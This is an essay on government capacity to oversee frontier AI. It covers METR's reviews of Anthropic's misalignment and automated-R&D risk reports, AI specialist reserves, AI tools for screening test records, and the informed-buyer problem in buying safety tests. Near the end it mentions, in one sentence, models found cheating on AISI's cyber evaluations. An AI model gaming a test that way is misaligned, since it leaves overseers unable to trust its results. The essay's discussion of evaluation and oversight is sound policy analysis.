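The work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how much a skilled outsider can find. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a report on the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm because of misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

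The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could block publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they depended on the company's goodwill.

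METR had criticised Anthropic before. In a February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version. An outsider with no legal power can therefore influence a company that is willing to listen.

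Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to a report on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). The company cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

METR had also been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use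 of its models.

The public can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that these redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A government should want to see the evidence for that judgement. Officials with a legal right of access could read it in full and keep it confidential, but they would need enough expertise to understand it.

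SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them.

The objection about authority is more convincing than the objection about independence, because METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would probably not have chosen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away after a harsh report. Amodei wants every frontier company to accept such evaluators, yet a company with more to hide could decline.

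Finding enough auditors is also a problem. If six companies each needed an assessment as large as the one at Anthropic, METR would need 15 full-time people for eleven weeks to answer one question about each company.

### Reservists and short-term recruits

A government could instead bring in experts temporarily when it needs them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for Law & AI and co-authors, proposes a national reserve of AI specialists that the US government could call up in a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model or a large cyber attack. The government would vet the reservists in advance, train them together and protect their regular jobs while they were away. It could also pay outside experts a retainer to be available at short notice.

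They argue that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that the most current knowledge is usually outside government. The first argument is right if "competitive" means what AI companies pay. At Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million per employee, 300 specialists would cost $384 million a year, about 38 times the budget of the US testing centre. But AISI pays its whole technical staff a small fraction of that. Cost is therefore a good reason not to employ hundreds of people at market rates, but a weak argument against a smaller permanent team on lower pay.

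The argument about current knowledge is harder to answer. Someone who left an AI company three years ago may not know how its latest models work. Reservists who still build models would know, so they would be especially useful in a new kind of incident.

Yet a reserve is difficult to set up. Even the faster US hiring routes usually take three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. Many clearances are open only to US citizens, which excludes a large share of the AI experts working in the country. One route lets the government share a recruit's cost with their employer, but it does not cover for-profit companies, where many of the experts work. Reservists may also have to sell shares to serve for a few weeks.

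The Institute for Law & AI also warns that companies may resist lending staff during a crisis because they need those people themselves. If Google's models caused the crisis, for example, its engineers would be the most useful reservists and would have the clearest conflict of interest. A permanent official would at least have to decide which questions those engineers could work on.

The paper itself treats a reserve as an addition to permanent staff. A reserve does not help with the weekly work of testing new models, and somebody has to choose and train the reservists before a crisis.

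The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, has a broader plan. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) wants Congress to fund the US Tech Force, which the administration announced in December 2025. The programme places groups of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. Mahmood suggests $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' pay. For 1,000 fellows, that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000.

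Mahmood also proposes a part-time reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year, about half of a normal working year, and keep their private jobs. Recruits would give up much less, but an evaluator who spent the other half of the year at an AI company would have a conflict of interest all year. A reservist from a university or a hospital would be a better choice to judge a company's safety claims.

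The same plan would let an agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the ordinary civil service rules and pay them more. Mahmood argues that rules meant to prevent favouritism now mainly cause delay. The limit of 20 guards against the overuse of such exemptions seen in the US customs service, but the agency should also have to test the candidates.

Even this plan does not rely on temporary staff alone. Mahmood also wants Congress to give the US testing centre a basis in law and more money, partly to protect its mission when a new president takes office. Most of the Tech Force's work would also differ from oversight. For example, a fellow who helps an agency choose software may never have to tell a powerful company that its model is unsafe.

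### AI tools for evaluators

AI can do part of the evaluators' work too. AISI already uses models to mark test answers, and METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models to analyse data. These tools cost little compared with a specialist's salary and can process far more text than a small team could read, but people still have to find out what the tools miss.

**Example – reading 10,000 test records (invented figures)**

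A test produces 10,000 records of a model's behaviour, and 100 of them show something dangerous. An AI tool flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless records.

Specialists now have to read 90 + 198 = 288 records instead of 10,000. But the tool missed 10 dangerous records among the 9,712 it did not flag. If the specialists read 500 of the unflagged records at random, they will find an average of 500 × 10 ÷ 9,712, or about 0.5, dangerous records. They are more likely than not to find none, and may conclude that the tool missed nothing.

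They could learn more by writing 100 dangerous records themselves, hiding them among the others and counting how many the tool flags.

The hidden records must resemble real dangers, so an expert has to write them. Even then, they only test how well the tool detects dangers the expert has thought of.

If the company under examination also supplies the AI model used to test its systems, that model may share their weaknesses, and the company could withdraw it. An overseer can reduce both risks by using tools from more than one developer and comparing their answers. As the tools improve, one evaluator will be able to do the work of several, so a government may need fewer people to run tests, but it will still need people who can tell when the tools are wrong.

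### The informed-buyer problem

An organisation that buys expert work has to know enough to say what it wants and to judge whether it got it. This is the informed-buyer problem. For example, a driver who knows nothing about cars cannot tell whether a repair was necessary.

**Example – two bids for a safety test (invented figures)**

A government agency wants to know whether a model's safeguards can withstand an attack. One firm offers to test them for $100,000, and another asks for $600,000.

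The cheaper firm tries 200 attacks that other researchers have published. The developer has read the same research and blocked them all, so the firm reports that the safeguards held. The other firm would have spent six weeks inventing new attacks and found three that worked.

An agency with no experts would probably choose the first firm and be satisfied with its report. An expert would have asked for new attacks in the contract.

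Some evidence suggests that informed buyers get better results. Decarolis, Giuffrida, Iossa and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied US federal contracts for services and construction. To isolate the effect of competence, they used the deaths of certain employees, which reduced an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. The study did not cover AI. An agency that buys AI safety tests may lose even more from a lack of skill, because a poor test is harder to notice than a late or expensive one.

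People who want to use more outsiders also recognise that agencies need expertise to judge what outsiders offer. Mahmood argues that agencies need technical experts to know which AI systems to buy. The Institute for Law & AI warns that hiring managers often lack the knowledge to assess specialists quickly, so borrowing outside experts does not remove the need for expertise within the agency. The FAA had a similar problem when it relied on Boeing's employees.

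It is less certain that contracting out makes an agency's own staff less skilled, since it could free them from routine work and give them time to learn. But evaluators learn a lot from running tests. For example, if a contractor had run AISI's cyber evaluations and sent only the scores, AISI might never have found out that the models were cheating.

President Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could read reports from the companies' auditors if the companies agreed to share them. But without its own technical staff, it would have the same difficulty as the agency in the example, however distinguished its members were.

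### What a government can buy

A government can pay outsiders to do most AI testing, but it should decide for itself what to test and what the results mean.

| Task | What outsiders can do | What permanent officials should do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tests | Contractors run them | Choose the tests and repeat some of them |
| Attacks on safeguards | Specialist firms and short-term recruits look for new weaknesses | Decide which dangers matter and check for conflicts of interest |
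| Audits of a company's controls | Private auditors check that staff follow them | Decide whether the controls are strict enough |
| Reading large numbers of records | AI tools flag suspicious ones | Test the tools and read a sample |
| Response to a crisis | Vetted reservists supply rare skills | Call them up, brief them and direct the work |
| Judging a safety case | Evaluators and scientific panels give advice | Reach the conclusion and defend it |
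| Orders and fines | Experts give evidence | Take the decision |

The people in the right-hand column need to stay for several years so they can tell when a company has quietly weakened a control, or when this year's test is easier than last year's. To do that, they have to remember the earlier version or know where to find it. They also need to answer to the public for their conclusions. A legislature can question an official about a decision to let a company release a model, but it may have no right to question a private auditor.

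Different officials can do different tasks in the column. A lawyer can write an order, and a manager can call up a reserve. But at least one person who judges a safety case should have run tests like the ones it describes, and the agency needs more than one person with that experience in case somebody leaves.

Contracts can also help keep knowledge inside the agency. The government could require a contractor to hand over its test software and full records as well as the scores, and to let an official work with its team. The agency could then run the test on the next model itself, or hire a different firm to do it.
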